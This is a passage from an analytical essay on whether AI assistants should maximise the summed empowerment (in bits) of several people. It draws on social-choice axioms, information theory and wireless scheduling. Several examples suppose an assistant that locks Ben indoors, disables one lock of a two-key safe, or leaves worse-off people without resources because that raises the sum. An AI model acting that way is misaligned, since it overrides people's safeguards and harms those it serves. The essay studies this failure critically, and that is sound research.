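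Their other objection in 2025 was that single states are too specific when several people are involved. The lamp and the door show how serious this can be. A state now specifies both the shade of the lamp and whether Ben is out, so Ben can only aim to be outside with the lamp at a particular shade, such as shade 37, and Ann will probably have chosen another. With ζ = 2, no discounting, and a robot that considers all of the other person's choices equally likely, Ann has 8.01 bits and Ben has 0.006 while the door is locked. Unlocking it raises Ben's score to 0.011 but lowers Ann's to 7.01, because she can no longer be sure where Ben will be. The sum falls by about one bit, so an assistant that maximises it keeps Ben locked in. The bounded aggregate with ξ = 1 does only slightly better, giving both plans the same score.

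A modeller could avoid this result by limiting Ben's goals to his own whereabouts, but that means drawing up lists again.

### Pattanaik and Xu's theorem

Even if everyone agreed on the description, control over one thing might still be worth more than control over another. Economists ran into this question when they tried to rank sets of options by the freedom of choice they offer, without asking which options the person prefers. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms:

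- Any two sets with a single option offer equal freedom, since neither offers a choice.
- Two options together offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

They proved that ranking sets by their number of options is the only ranking that satisfies all three axioms. The sets {a} and {c} tie, so adding b to both makes {a, b} tie with {b, c}. Likewise, {b} and {d} tie, so adding c to both makes {b, c} tie with {c, d}. Any two pairs therefore tie, and by the second axiom every pair ranks above every single option. Repeating these steps extends the result to larger sets.

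When outcomes are certain, counting one person's options ranks sets in the same order as counting bits, so anyone who accepts the axioms has to rank sets by bits. But the theorem fixes only the order. For a set of k options, the scores k, log₂ k and −1/k all give this order but differ in how much an extra option adds. If a set offers the same freedom whoever holds it, we can use the theorem to tell whether Ann has more freedom than Ben. Summing their empowerment also requires knowing whether Ann's gain is larger than Ben's loss, which the theorem doesn't determine.

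Pattanaik and Xu were unhappy with their own result, which they called the "naive principle of simply counting". According to van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, they saw it as a kind of impossibility theorem and blamed the third axiom. By the first axiom, having only a train offers as much freedom as having only a blue car. The third axiom then implies that adding a red car to both leaves them equal, even though one person can now choose between a train and a car while the other can choose only the colour of a car. Van Hees shows that counting is compatible with natural distance-sensitive versions of the axioms only if all options are equally different from one another, which the shades of a lamp clearly are not.

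Several economists tried to repair the rule. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, proposed comparing the range the options span, so that the shades between the darkest and the brightest add nothing. By that measure, a right to express only the two most extreme political opinions offers as much freedom of speech as a right to express the moderate ones too. Van Hees finds this odd, while Klemisch-Ahlert accepts it. Pattanaik and Xu later suggested sorting similar options into groups and counting the groups. If shades up to 31 steps apart count as similar, Ann's 256 shades form 8 groups, or 3 bits. Somebody still has to choose the 31-step cutoff. The method also ignores how much the groups differ, so a train and a bus count as two groups, and so do a train and a glass of wine.

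Allowing for degrees of difference quickly leads to contradictions. One of van Hees's proofs needs only four evenly spaced options, such as shades 1 to 4. It keeps the first axiom, but when the same option is added to two tied sets, the set it was further from now ranks higher. Distance is measured to the nearest member of the set. The sets {1} and {4} tie. Shade 3 is further from 1 than from 4, so {1, 3} ranks above {3, 4}. Shade 2 is one step from both sets, so adding it keeps the order, and {1, 2, 3} ranks above {2, 3, 4}. Adding shade 2 before shade 3 reverses the ranking. Van Hees finds similar contradictions for other ways of measuring distance from a set, though he notes that theories of diversity with different starting points avoid them.

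### Worthless options and overall freedom

Sen thought the more basic fault was ignoring preferences altogether. If freedom is measured by counting options, somebody choosing among three things they find bad, awful and dreadful has as much freedom as somebody choosing among three things they find good, excellent and superb. Bits have the same defect, since an assistant that offered Ben eight unpleasant chores to choose from would give him 3 bits.

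One response is to count only options that some reasonable person in Ben's position might consider the best available. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) surveys several such rules. If reasonable people would want the lamp only for reading, watching a film or sleeping, Ann has three options, or 1.6 bits. Sen's example is still a problem, because each of the three dreadful options might be the least dreadful to somebody. Another rule, by Pattanaik and Xu, solves this by also discarding any option that every reasonable preference ranks below something in the other set. The three dreadful options then count for nothing when compared with the three good ones. But the number of options counted in a set now depends on which set it is compared with, so the rule doesn't give each person a fixed score that an assistant could add up.

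The philosopher Ian Carter defended a value-neutral measure in his 1999 book *A Measure of Freedom*. He argued that freedom has value beyond that of the particular things a person is free to do, partly because people don't know in advance what they will come to want. A measure that weighted every option by its value would only measure how good the options were, so saying that freedom is also valuable would add little. Such a measure could also imply that a government takes away no freedom when it bans only things that nobody likes. Van Hees similarly holds that preferences affect how valuable a person's freedom is, but not how much of it there is.

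Carter's argument suits empowerment well, since the assistant is supposed to help people without knowing what they want. He also measured freedom by the physical extent of the actions open to a person, which suggests a good reply to the lamp example. Ben's front door leads to the street, the shops and the station. If he could reach any of 1,000 places within the time horizon, unlocking the door would give him almost 10 bits, more than Ann gets from her lamp. The example makes Ben's choice look small partly because it leaves out the places beyond the door.

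This reply doesn't cover choices that matter for their own sake. A dying patient who can decide whether to see their family has 1 bit of empowerment, and a longer horizon won't add more. Carter's argument is also about how much freedom a person has. To justify the sum, one would have to add that equal amounts of freedom are equally important, whatever people are free to do.

A designer who rejects that claim could give options different weights. Barberà and colleagues describe a result by Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy in which axioms about scarce options imply that each option has a numerical weight and that a set's rank depends on the total weight of its options. But multiplying all of a person's weights by the same number doesn't change a gain measured in bits. If staying in and going out each count as 1,000 options, unlocking the door takes Ben from log₂ 1,000 to log₂ 2,000, which is still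 a gain of 1 bit. The door is worth more than 1 bit only if going out has a larger weight than staying in.

Heitzig and Potham mention that the robot could obtain such weights by learning what people want and weighting each goal by how likely the person is to have it. If the robot is 99.9% sure that Ben wants to go out, unlocking his door raises his score by about 10 bits. The comparison between Ann and Ben then depends on the robot's beliefs about what they want, and empowerment was supposed to make those beliefs unnecessary.

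## Whether the bits of people who share a world add up

Even if a bit were the same amount of empowerment for everybody, adding could still go wrong, because two people can control the same thing. Ann and Ben may share a staircase, a bank account or a safe, and their separate scores might count that shared control once, twice or not at all. One way to find out is to compare the sum with joint empowerment, the capacity of everyone's actions taken together. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020) describes this as the agents' collective empowerment "if seen as a single organism".

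### Separate lives

Suppose Ann can enter any of eight rooms in her house and Ben any of four in his, and neither can affect where the other goes. Ann's empowerment is 3 bits and Ben's is 2. Together they can bring about 8 × 4 = 32 combinations, which is 5 bits, so their joint empowerment equals the sum of their separate scores. The two are also equal when outcomes are uncertain, because the capacities of independent channels add, a standard result that goes back to Claude Shannon.

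The uncertainty about both results together is at most the uncertainty about Ann's result plus the uncertainty about Ben's. Once both actions are known, the remaining uncertainty about both results is exactly the sum of the remaining uncertainties about each, because chance events in the two houses are independent. The joint mutual information is the first uncertainty minus the remaining one, so it cannot exceed the sum of the separate mutual informations. It equals that sum when Ann and Ben choose independently.

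In *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents* (2012), Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv examined what happens as two simulated agents get closer. The agents stand on a line of tiles, and each can step left, step right or stay. They cannot share a tile, and both see the final positions. With two empty tiles between them, neither can block the other, so each has log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of empowerment, and the joint capacity is 3.17 bits.

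When the two agents have one empty tile between them, both may try to step onto it. A coin toss then decides who gets it, and the result is the same as if one had stepped and the other had stayed. The nine pairs of moves therefore produce only eight distinct results, or 3 bits. When the agents stand next to each other, there are six distinct results, or 2.58 bits.

These figures assume that the agents can coordinate, for example by never both stepping onto the middle tile. If they have to choose independently, the group's capacity is 2.92 bits with one empty tile and 2.5 bits with none. Capdepuy and colleagues also searched many small made-up channels, with two actions per agent and four outcomes, and found that coordination never more than doubled the group's capacity, but they don't prove this limit in general.

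Physical contact alone doesn't stop the scores from adding up. If the agents can only step left or right, together they have exactly 2 bits, even when they start side by side and sometimes bump into each other. All four pairs of moves still produce different final positions, so anyone who sees those positions can tell what each agent did.

### One lamp with two switches

A staircase lamp has a switch at the top, which Ann uses, and another at the bottom, which Ben uses. Flipping either switch changes whether the lamp is on. The only outcome that matters is whether the lamp ends up on, so their joint empowerment is 1 bit.

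Ann's score depends on whether the modeller assumes she knows Ben's setting or treats it as a coin toss. If she knows it, she can choose whether the lamp is on, which gives her 1 bit. Ben also has 1 bit if he knows her setting, so the sum is 2 bits. If each person's setting is a coin toss to the other, nothing either of them does changes the odds that the lamp will be on, so each has 0 bits and the sum is 0.

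Both ways of scoring Ann appear in the literature. In *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, Chen and Prokopenko (2024) distinguish context-free empowerment, which averages over the circumstances and then computes a capacity, from context-dependent empowerment, which computes a capacity for each circumstance and then averages. If Ben's setting is one of the circumstances, Ann has 0 bits of context-free empowerment and 1 bit of context-dependent empowerment, so an objective defined only as "empowerment" leaves her score ambiguous.

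Effective empowerment, as researchers who train assistants usually define it, relates Ann's actions to what happens while everybody else behaves as usual, so Ben counts as noise. Heitzig and Potham do much the same for capability-based power, since their first axiom for capability averages other people's behaviour over all the goals those people might have. If Ben is as likely to want the lamp on as off, Ann attains each of her two possible goals half the time. With ζ = 2 and no discounting, she scores −1 bit, the same as for a coin toss she can't influence. Ben scores the same, so the sum is −2 bits.

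The total of 2 bits also somewhat overstates Ann and Ben's control, because they can't both use it at once. Whoever flips their switch last decides the outcome, since only that person can respond to the other's setting. Capdepuy and colleagues deal with this by letting the agents share information in advance, such as a plan, instead of letting each see the other's action. Ann and Ben could agree that she decides on even nights and he decides on odd nights, while the other leaves their switch alone. Each then has half a bit per night on average, and the sum is 1 bit, equal to their joint empowerment. Capdepuy and colleagues prove that shared information can allow new ways of dividing control between agents, but can't raise the total above what the agents could achieve by acting independently, not counting whatever the shared information already reveals.

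### The order of the three values

The lamp is an extreme case. Suppose Ann and Ben each hold a key to a safe that opens only if both turn their keys, and each turns theirs half the time, independently. The safe then opens a quarter of the time, so the uncertainty about whether it opens is about 0.81 bits. Their two choices fully determine the result, so this is also the joint mutual information.

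If Ann knows what Ben has done, she has 1 bit when he has turned his key and 0 when he hasn't, or 0.5 on average. Ben's score is the same, so the sum is 1 bit. If Ann treats Ben as noise, the safe stays shut when she doesn't turn her key and opens half the time when she does. Knowing her action therefore reduces the uncertainty about the safe from 0.81 bits to an average of 0.5, so her score is 0.31 bits. Ben's is the same, and the sum is 0.62.

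The table compares these cases, assuming that everyone chooses each of their options equally often.

| Shared world | Sum, others as noise (bits) | Joint (bits) | Sum, others known (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate houses with 8 and 4 rooms | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Safe with two keys | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1.0 |
| Lamp with two switches | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The values never decrease from left to right, and this holds generally when people act independently and the scores refer to the same outcome. The proof uses the chain rule for mutual information. If A and B are the two people's actions and S is the outcome, then

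MI(A, B; S) = MI(A; S) + MI(B; S | A)

The information that Ann's and Ben's actions together carry about the outcome equals the information Ann's action carries, plus the information Ben's action adds once Ann's is known.

If A and B are independent, knowing A can't make B less informative about S. Ann's action on its own carries no information about Ben's, so MI(B; S | A) equals the information that A and S together carry about B. This cannot be less than the information that S carries alone. Replacing the last term of the chain rule with the smaller MI(B; S) therefore gives a lower limit on the joint value. By the same reasoning, MI(A; S | B) is at least MI(A; S), and substituting it for the first term gives an upper limit:

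MI(A; S) + MI(B; S) ≤ MI(A, B; S) ≤ MI(A; S | B) + MI(B; S | A)

For two people, the joint value is halfway between the two sums. It differs from each by MI(A; B | S), the information that someone who has seen the outcome gains about Ben's action by learning Ann's. This difference is zero for separate houses and 0.19 bits for the safe. It is one bit for the lamp, because anyone who sees the lamp and Ann's switch can work out how Ben's is set.

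With more people, the order stays the same but the gaps can grow. If ten people each have a switch for the same lamp, their individual empowerments add up to 0 bits when the others' actions are treated as noise and 10 bits when those actions are known. Their joint empowerment is still 1 bit. A sum over ten people can be at most ten times their joint empowerment because, as van der Heiden and colleagues note, joint empowerment is an upper bound on each agent's own.

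The proof fails if people copy one another. Suppose Ben's switch is broken, but he always makes the same move as Ann. His move predicts the lamp as well as hers does, so with others treated as noise, each person's move has 1 bit of mutual information with the lamp, and the sum is 2. With others known, the sum is 0, because neither move adds any information about the lamp to the other, so the order of the two sums is reversed. An assistant that estimates effective empowerment from observed behaviour could therefore credit Ben with control he doesn't have.

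The proof also compares the three values under a single pattern of behaviour, but empowerment is a maximum, taken separately for each person with the others' habits held fixed. If Ann and Ben both always turn their keys, either could keep the safe shut by stopping, so each has 1 bit and the sum is 2. If neither ever turns a key, neither can open the safe alone, and the sum is 0. Their joint empowerment is 1 bit in both cases. The sum can therefore move from its minimum to its maximum when only their habits change.

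### Other people as interference

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (April 2026) handles the problem of habits by solving for everybody's behaviour at once. It models a population as an interference channel, the engineering term for several transmitters that each send to their own receiver over a shared medium. Each agent's actions are the signal, its own later state is the receiver, and the other agents' actions are noise.

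The calculation starts by estimating how much a small push by each agent would change every agent's later state. Each agent has limited power to spread over its possible pushes, and does best by concentrating it on those that strongly affect its own state and meet little noise. Each agent's pushes act as noise for the others, so its best choice depends on theirs. An algorithm called iterative water-filling revises the agents' choices in turn until they reach a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can raise its own capacity by changing only its own choice.

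In the simplest case, each person can push in only one direction, and their empowerment is

½ log₂(1 + signal power / (sensor noise + interference))

Suppose Ann and Ben can each push with 15 times the power of the sensor noise. If they don't affect each other, each has ½ log₂ 16 = 2 bits of empowerment, and the sum is 4. Now suppose each push also reaches the other person's state at half strength, which means a quarter of the power. This adds interference of 3.75 to the sensor noise of 1, and each person's empowerment falls to about 1.03 bits. The sum falls to about 2.1 bits, but their joint empowerment falls only to about 3.7, because someone who saw both states could largely work out how hard each person had pushed.

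At the equilibrium, every score refers to the same pattern of behaviour, and the agents act independently. The lower limit from the chain rule therefore applies, and the sum of these capacities can't exceed joint empowerment. (Each person's score here concerns only their own state, but leaving out the rest of the world can only lower the score.) If one added the capacities, the total would be the control that everybody could exercise at the same time without coordinating or knowing what anyone else was doing. It would leave out control that people have only together.

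The interference in this model comes from what others would do if they used all their power to control their own states, which may be very different from what they actually do. A strong neighbour who sits still lowers Ann's score as much as one who pushes constantly. That seems reasonable if she has to worry about what the neighbour might do, but it is rather pessimistic if she can trust the neighbour.

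In one experiment, an elastic tendon joins the tips of two motorised pendulums, and each acts to maximise control over its own angle. If one motor is much stronger, its pendulum tends to swing upright and stay there, while the tendon restrains the weaker one. If the motors are similar, both pendulums can reach the top. Both then have high empowerment, though each score is generally lower than in states where one pendulum dominates. If the stronger pendulum instead acts to maximise the other's empowerment, a weak one can reach positions it could not reach by itself.

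The other experiment simulates a flock of 125 agents that tend to line up with their neighbours. As they align, each has less control over its own direction, and average empowerment falls steadily. If each agent also acts to maximise its own empowerment, the flock splits into two streams moving in opposite directions, and the average stays much higher. Because the number of agents is fixed, the sum also stays much higher than it does with alignment alone, although no agent is trying to raise it.

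### Steiner's law of conservation

These examples suggest that a population's total control can rise and fall. The political philosopher Hillel Steiner argued in *An Essay on Rights* (1994) that total liberty, by contrast, stays constant. Under his proposed "Law of Conservation of Liberty", any freedom one person gains is freedom someone else loses.

David Schmidtz sets out the argument in *Comments on Hillel Steiner's Essay on Rights* (1996), a review available from Bleeding Heart Libertarians. Steiner holds that a person is unfree to do something only if another person makes it impossible, and that no two people can have the same fully specified freedom at the same time. Boris Becker and John McEnroe were both free to compete at Wimbledon in 1990, but they couldn't both be free to win it. New technology doesn't change this. If everyone learns to brew beer at home, each bottle Ann puts in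 her fridge makes her free to fetch it and Ben unfree to do so.

Repression has the same structure on this view. In a note to his earlier paper *How Free* (1983), Steiner cites the young Karl Marx, who observed that freedom of the press exists even under censorship, because the censor has it.

Schmidtz objects that Becker and McEnroe were each free to concede the match, even though they couldn't both concede it, because neither was preventing the other from doing so. Similarly, someone is in a natural sense free to take a seat on a bus because nobody else is going to take it. Steiner defines freedom so that people's freedoms exclude one another, and someone who starts from a different definition has no reason to accept the law.

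Slavery is probably the hardest case for Steiner. *Libertarianism and Liberty, Part 3*, an essay on whether a society's freedom can be added up, argues that if anything could make a country freer, it would be abolition in the United States, which freed about 12% of the population. The essay adds that the case would be easy only if abolition had not affected anyone else's freedom. Slaveholders did lose control over other people's labour, so something must be subtracted. But Steiner's law requires their loss to equal the slaves' gain exactly, and it is hard to see why it should.

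G. A. Cohen described another awkward case in 1983. Ten people are in a locked room with a single key, which will let only one of them out. None of them wants to go. Cohen concluded that each of them is free to leave, although they are not free to leave together. If each person's empowerment is calculated on the assumption that the others will stay, each has 1 bit, and the sum is 10 bits. But the group can bring about only eleven outcomes, since either nobody leaves or one of the ten does, so its joint empowerment is log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits.

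The sum of people's bits is conserved in one special case. Suppose ten independent lamps each have one switch, and each switch belongs to one person. Each switch gives its owner 1 bit, so the sum is 10 bits however the switches are divided. An assistant that maximises the sum has no reason to prefer giving Ann and Ben five switches each over giving Ann all ten.

If all control were like this, a maximiser of the total would be indifferent among all distributions, including one in which a single person controlled everything. Its choices would then depend on how it broke ties or on small measurement errors. Schmidtz points out that a constant total is convenient for Steiner's own theory of rights, because nobody can justify invading some people's liberty by claiming that it increases the total. But a constant total also can't guide an assistant's choices.

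Even with the ten lamps, the total stays constant only if it includes everyone who owns a switch. An assistant that controlled three of the lamps could raise the human total from 7 bits to 10 by giving people those switches, though it would still be indifferent about who received them. Outside such cases the total isn't constant, since an assistant that frees a stuck door in Ben's house adds to his bits without taking any from Ann.

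### Control counted twice or not at all

Whether other people's actions are treated as known or as noise can reverse what a sum-maximising assistant does. Suppose the assistant could disconnect Ben's switch from the staircase lamp, so that only Ann's worked. Joint empowerment would stay at 1 bit. If others' actions are treated as known, disconnecting the switch lowers the sum from 2 bits to 1, so the assistant leaves it alone. If they are treated as noise, disconnecting it raises the sum from 0 bits to 1, because Ben can no longer interfere with Ann's control of the lamp, so the assistant disconnects it.

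When the sum treats everyone else's actions as known, it measures how much each person could still change the outcome. Control that ten people share then counts ten times, and the assistant has a reason to keep installing switches for the same lamp. Counting this way is sometimes reasonable. People on a long staircase benefit from a switch on every floor, even though the household still controls only one lamp, and joint empowerment would miss that benefit. But the extra bits represent access to the lamp, so a total of 10 bits doesn't mean the household can bring about 1,024 different states of the world.

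When the sum treats other people's actions as noise, it measures how much each person can influence the outcome without relying on anyone else. This is useful if people can't communicate or don't trust each other, but it undervalues arrangements that are meant to require cooperation. For example, a two-key safe is designed so that neither Ann nor Ben can open it alone. If each turns their key half the time, each has 0.31 bits of influence, for a sum of 0.62. If the assistant disables Ben's lock and Ann still turns her key half the time, she has 1 bit and Ben has 0, so the sum rises to 1. An assistant maximizing this sum would therefore remove the safeguard.

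## Whether new options go to people who already have many

Suppose Ann has eight options, Ben has one, and an assistant can create one new option for either of them. A ninth option would add log₂(9/8), or 0.17 bits, to Ann's score, while a second option would add one bit to Ben's. An assistant that maximises the sum therefore helps Ben, because the logarithm makes each further option worth less to somebody who already has many. Examples like this do not establish that summing bits is enough to address inequality.

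But assistants mostly hand out money, hours of help, equipment or access, and only some of these create options one at a time. The return curve f(m) gives the number of bits a person gains from m units of a resource. If each unit doubles a person's options, they gain one bit per unit however many they already have, and the sum gives the assistant no reason to prefer whoever is behind. Who gets the next unit therefore depends on the shape of the curve. (In what follows, Ann's resources affect only Ann's bits and Ben's affect only Ben's.)

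### People with the same return curve

Suppose Ann has 8 units, Ben has 2, and the assistant has 10 more to divide between them. They have the same return curve. The table gives the division with the highest sum for three possible curves.

| Returns | Curve f(m) | Best division of the 10 new units | Final bits, Ann and Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing | log₂(1 + m) | 2 to Ann, 8 to Ben | 3.5 and 3.5 |
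| Constant | m | Any | 20 in total |
| Increasing | m²/10 | All 10 to Ann | 32.4 and 0.4 |

Returns diminish when each unit multiplies a person's options by less than the previous unit. This happens when people use the units to get more of the same kind of thing, such as films for a collection. It can happen even when the number of options grows faster than the number of units. Suppose the number of places someone can drive to grows with the square of their fuel. Ten units of fuel would let one person reach 100 places, or two people with five units each reach 25 places each. An assistant maximizing the total number of places would give all the fuel to one person, while one maximizing total bits would split it, because two people with 25 places each have 9.3 bits between them and one person with 100 places has 6.6.

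Returns are constant when each unit of a resource multiplies a person's options by the same factor, as when each unit adds a separate choice. Heitzig and Potham suggest that money may work this way if people can pay others to make independent choices in their favour. If Ann can pay somebody €100 to do whichever of two jobs she picks, then with €1,000 she can hire ten people and choose among 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is 10 bits. The sum is also 10 bits if Ann and Ben hire five people each. There are eleven ways to divide the ten hires between them, and an assistant that picked one at random would leave Ann or Ben with nothing 2 times in 11.

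This example counts only Ann's bits of empowerment. Whoever does the job she picks gives up choosing how to spend the day, so some of the control she buys is control that person had before. If the total includes the people she hires, money may add fewer bits to it than to her own score.

Returns increase when each unit multiplies the options by more than the last one did. Thresholds are the obvious case, since half a train fare doesn't buy a ticket. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham trained a robot in a small grid world where a locked door blocked a simulated person. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way, and the largest gains in the person's power came from the actions that gave access to new regions. If two people were behind two such doors and the robot had time to open only one, dividing its time equally would help neither. The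 linked pendulums in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* also have a threshold. When each motor served only its own pendulum, neither pendulum reached the top with less than about 0.5 units of torque.

With increasing returns, a small lead can decide who gets all the remaining units. Suppose m units give a person m²/10 bits of empowerment, and Ann and Ben start with none. The first unit is worth 0.1 bits to either of them, and a coin toss gives it to Ann. The second is then worth 0.3 bits to Ann but only 0.1 to Ben, so an assistant that hands out units one at a time to maximize the sum will give her all the rest.

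The bounded aggregate is more resistant to this. Heitzig and Potham analyse how it would divide a resource between two people with the same curve, and find that it generally favours an equal split. The exception is a curve so convex that 2^(−ξf(m)) stops being convex. In terms of slopes, 2^(−ξf(m)) is convex as long as

f″(m) < ξ ln 2 × f′(m)²

where f′ is the slope of the curve and f″ is the rate at which the slope rises. On the curve m²/10 with ξ = 1, this holds once a person has more than about 2.7 units. If Ann and Ben start with nothing, the bounded aggregate is highest when one of them gets everything, as long as the budget is below about 5.9 units. Above that, an equal split is best. Raising ξ to 4 halves the 5.9, which fits Heitzig and Potham's remark that a larger ξ makes the split more equal.

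With 10 units, an equal split gives each person 2.5 bits, while giving everything to one person produces 10 bits. The bounded aggregate favors the equal split, which reduces the total from 10 bits to 5.

### When one person gains more from each unit

People rarely have the same return curve. Suppose a unit of money buys Ann three separate yes-or-no choices, such as whether to go to a particular concert. Ben needs special transport, so the same money buys him only one. Ann gains 3 bits per unit and Ben gains 1. Neither has anything yet, and the assistant has 10 units to give out.

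The sum is highest when Ann gets all ten units, which gives her 30 bits and Ben 0. Each unit given to Ben instead would lower the total by 2 bits. Ann's starting point doesn't matter, so the assistant would still give her all ten units if she already had 300 bits.

The bounded aggregate is highest when moving a little money between Ann and Ben, in either direction, no longer raises it. With constant returns, this happens when Ann is (log₂ 3)/ξ bits ahead of Ben, or about 1.6 bits at ξ = 1. Ben then gets 7.1 of the 10 units. The table compares this with other divisions.

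| Division | Units, Ann and Ben | Bits, Ann and Ben | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | 10 and 0 | 30 and 0 | 30 |
| Bounded aggregate, ξ = 0.1 | 6.5 and 3.5 | 19.4 and 3.5 | 22.9 |
| Equal money | 5 and 5 | 15 and 5 | 20 |
| Bounded aggregate, ξ = 1 | 2.9 and 7.1 | 8.7 and 7.1 | 15.8 |
| Equal bits | 2.5 and 7.5 | 7.5 and 7.5 | 15 |

Maximising the sum leaves Ben with none of the control this money could have given him. Maximising the bounded aggregate with ξ = 1 instead gives Ben 7.1 bits and takes 21.3 from Ann, so the total falls by nearly half. The gap between her loss and his gain is far larger when measured in options. Hers fall from about a billion to about 410, while his rise from 1 to about 140. I find it hard to care much that Ann loses most of a billion combinations, but someone who takes bits seriously as a unit has to count her loss as three times Ben's gain.

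The bounded aggregate doesn't always protect Ben, though. If ξ is below about 0.05, it also gives Ann all ten units. Even at ξ = 1, about the first half unit goes to her, because when neither has anything, the only difference between them is her higher return.

Amartya Sen made the same complaint about utilitarianism in his 1973 book *On Economic Inequality*. He imagined a disabled person who gets half as much utility as another person from any given income, and pointed out that a utilitarian would also give the disabled person less money. He proposed a "weak equity axiom", which requires that a person who is worse off at every level of income receive the larger income. The sum of bits violates this axiom. In this example, the bounded aggregate with ξ = 1 satisfies it once the budget exceeds about 1.6 units.

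Robert Nozick's "utility monster" is a being that turns resources into happiness so efficiently that a utilitarian would give it everything. Capability-based power limits how much any one goal can add, but there is no limit on how many goals a person can have, so Ann gets everything because she can attain a great many.

One could reply that the assistant should maximize the total and then leave redistribution to governments or families. This works for money if Ann can hand over what she hasn't spent, but it doesn't work for bits, since she can't give Ben three of her concert choices if he can't get to a concert. If somebody does redistribute the money, Ben still gains 1 bit per unit, and the total falls just as it would have if the assistant had given him the money directly.

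### Water-filling

The example with constant returns is extreme because Ann's advantage never shrinks. A less extreme example uses the curve log₂(1 + am), where a measures how much a person can do with each unit. Communications engineers use this formula for a noisy channel, with m as the signal power and a as the strength of the channel relative to the noise. For a person, a can represent how strongly their efforts affect the world compared with chance disturbances. In this example, a is 4 for Ann and 0.5 for Ben.

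If a person already has m units, a little more adds bits at a rate proportional to

a / (1 + am) = 1 / (m + 1/a)

The sum therefore grows fastest when the next bit of resource goes to whoever has the smaller m + 1/a. Before either person has any resource, this number is 0.25 for Ann and 2 for Ben. Ann gets all of the first 1.75 units, which bring her number up to Ben's, and every further unit is divided equally between them.

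When Ben gets his first drop, Ann already has log₂(1 + 4 × 1.75) = 3 bits, and her lead stays at 3 bits from then on. When the water stands at height L in both tanks, 1 + am equals aL, so Ann has log₂(4L) bits and Ben has log₂(0.5L). Ann therefore keeps eight times as many effective options as Ben, however large the budget becomes.

With 10 units to divide, maximising the sum gives Ann 5.9 and Ben 4.1, which yields 4.61 and 1.61 bits of empowerment. Giving them 5 units each would lower the total by only 0.03 bits. Maximising the sum divides resources most unequally when they are scarce and almost equally when they are plentiful.

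Whether a budget is scarce depends on how many people share it. With ten people like Ann and one like Ben, the assistant has to fill ten tanks to height 2 first, so Ben gets nothing until the budget exceeds 17.5 units.

Under the bounded aggregate with ξ = 1, Ben starts receiving resources when the budget passes 0.46 units, and afterwards he stays 1.5 bits behind Ann (in general, 3/(1 + ξ) bits). With 10 units, Ann has 3.7 bits and Ben has 2.2, and the total is only 0.37 bits below its maximum. With constant returns, the same rule left it 14.2 bits below. Reducing inequality therefore lowers the total much less when returns diminish, because the units that the assistant withholds from Ann would have added little to her score.

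*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* also uses water-filling, but gives each agent its own power budget, so no agent can lose its share to a stronger neighbour. An assistant that divides one budget among several people uses the same mathematics without that protection.

### Evidence from radio networks

Nearly the same problem arises in mobile phone networks. A base station has limited time and power to share among phones, some close by and others far away or behind walls. The amount of information a phone can send or receive is a channel capacity, just as empowerment is, so a network that maximises total capacity is a practical test of adding up bits.

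*Information capacity and power control in single-cell multiuser communications* (Knopp and Humblet, 1995) shows how to maximise the total capacity from many phones to one base station when signal strengths keep changing. Only one phone should transmit at any moment, using the whole band, and phones should use more power when their channels are good and less when they are bad. The textbook *Fundamentals of Wireless Communication* explains that this works well because, in a large network, some phone's channel is almost always near its peak, so the network can serve whichever phone has the best channel at that moment.

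This rule is fair in the long run if all the phones have equally good channels on average, because each phone eventually gets its turn, but it is unfair if some channels are persistently worse. *Fundamental Limits of CDF-Based Scheduling* (2015) notes that the base station tends to pick nearby phones more often because their signals are stronger on average. *A Survey on QoE-oriented Wireless Resources Scheduling* (2017) warns that maximising throughput can starve users with poor channels. TU Berlin's *Scheduling Algorithms*, a course text, says these are the users who most need help.

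The same distinction applies to people. If Ann can make better use of the assistant on Mondays and Ben can on Tuesdays, maximising the sum means it helps each of them on their better day. If Ann can make better use of it every day, maximising the sum means it never helps Ben.

Engineers responded with proportional fairness, which according to the survey comes from a 1997 paper by Frank Kelly. An allocation is proportionally fair if no other feasible allocation would produce percentage gains that add up to more than the percentage losses. Suppose a time slot carries 3 bits if Ann uses it and 1 bit if Ben does. If Ann has six of ten slots and Ben has four, she gets 18 bits and he gets 4. Moving one slot to Ben would reduce her total by 17% and increase his by 25%, so the allocation isn't proportionally fair. An even split is proportionally fair, because moving slots either way would give one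 of them the same percentage that the other loses.

*High Speed Railway Wireless Communications* (2014) gives an equivalent definition: a proportionally fair allocation maximises the sum of the logarithms of the users' rates. On a single channel, this means giving everyone equal airtime, as *Proportional Fairness in Multi-channel Multi-rate Wireless Networks* explains. A scheduler can approximate it by serving the phone whose current possible rate is highest relative to its own average. If Ann could get 4 bits now and averages 4, while Ben could get 1.5 and averages 1, the scheduler serves Ben. Ben is served when his channel is unusually good, which preserves much of the benefit that Knopp and Humblet identified. According to TU Berlin, every 3G, 4G and 5G system uses this kind of scheduler.

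This is fairly strong evidence against relying on the logarithm in the definition of the bit to produce fairness. Radio engineers were already adding up bits, and they still had to take a second logarithm to keep users with poor channels from getting almost no data. The parallel is imperfect because phone users receive and use the bits, while a person's empowerment only describes what they could do. Phone users with a bad signal can also move closer to the base station, whereas Ben may always need special transport.

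Fairness also reduces total throughput in these networks. *Selective Fair Scheduling over Fading Channels* (2018) simulated ten users with good channels and gradually added users whose channels were 20 decibels worse, a factor of 100. Proportional fairness lost almost 10% of the maximum throughput with one weak user and 40% with ten. To reduce this loss, the paper proposes not serving some weak users at all. That may be acceptable for a network that can send them elsewhere, but an assistant that did the same would again leave out the people with the least control.

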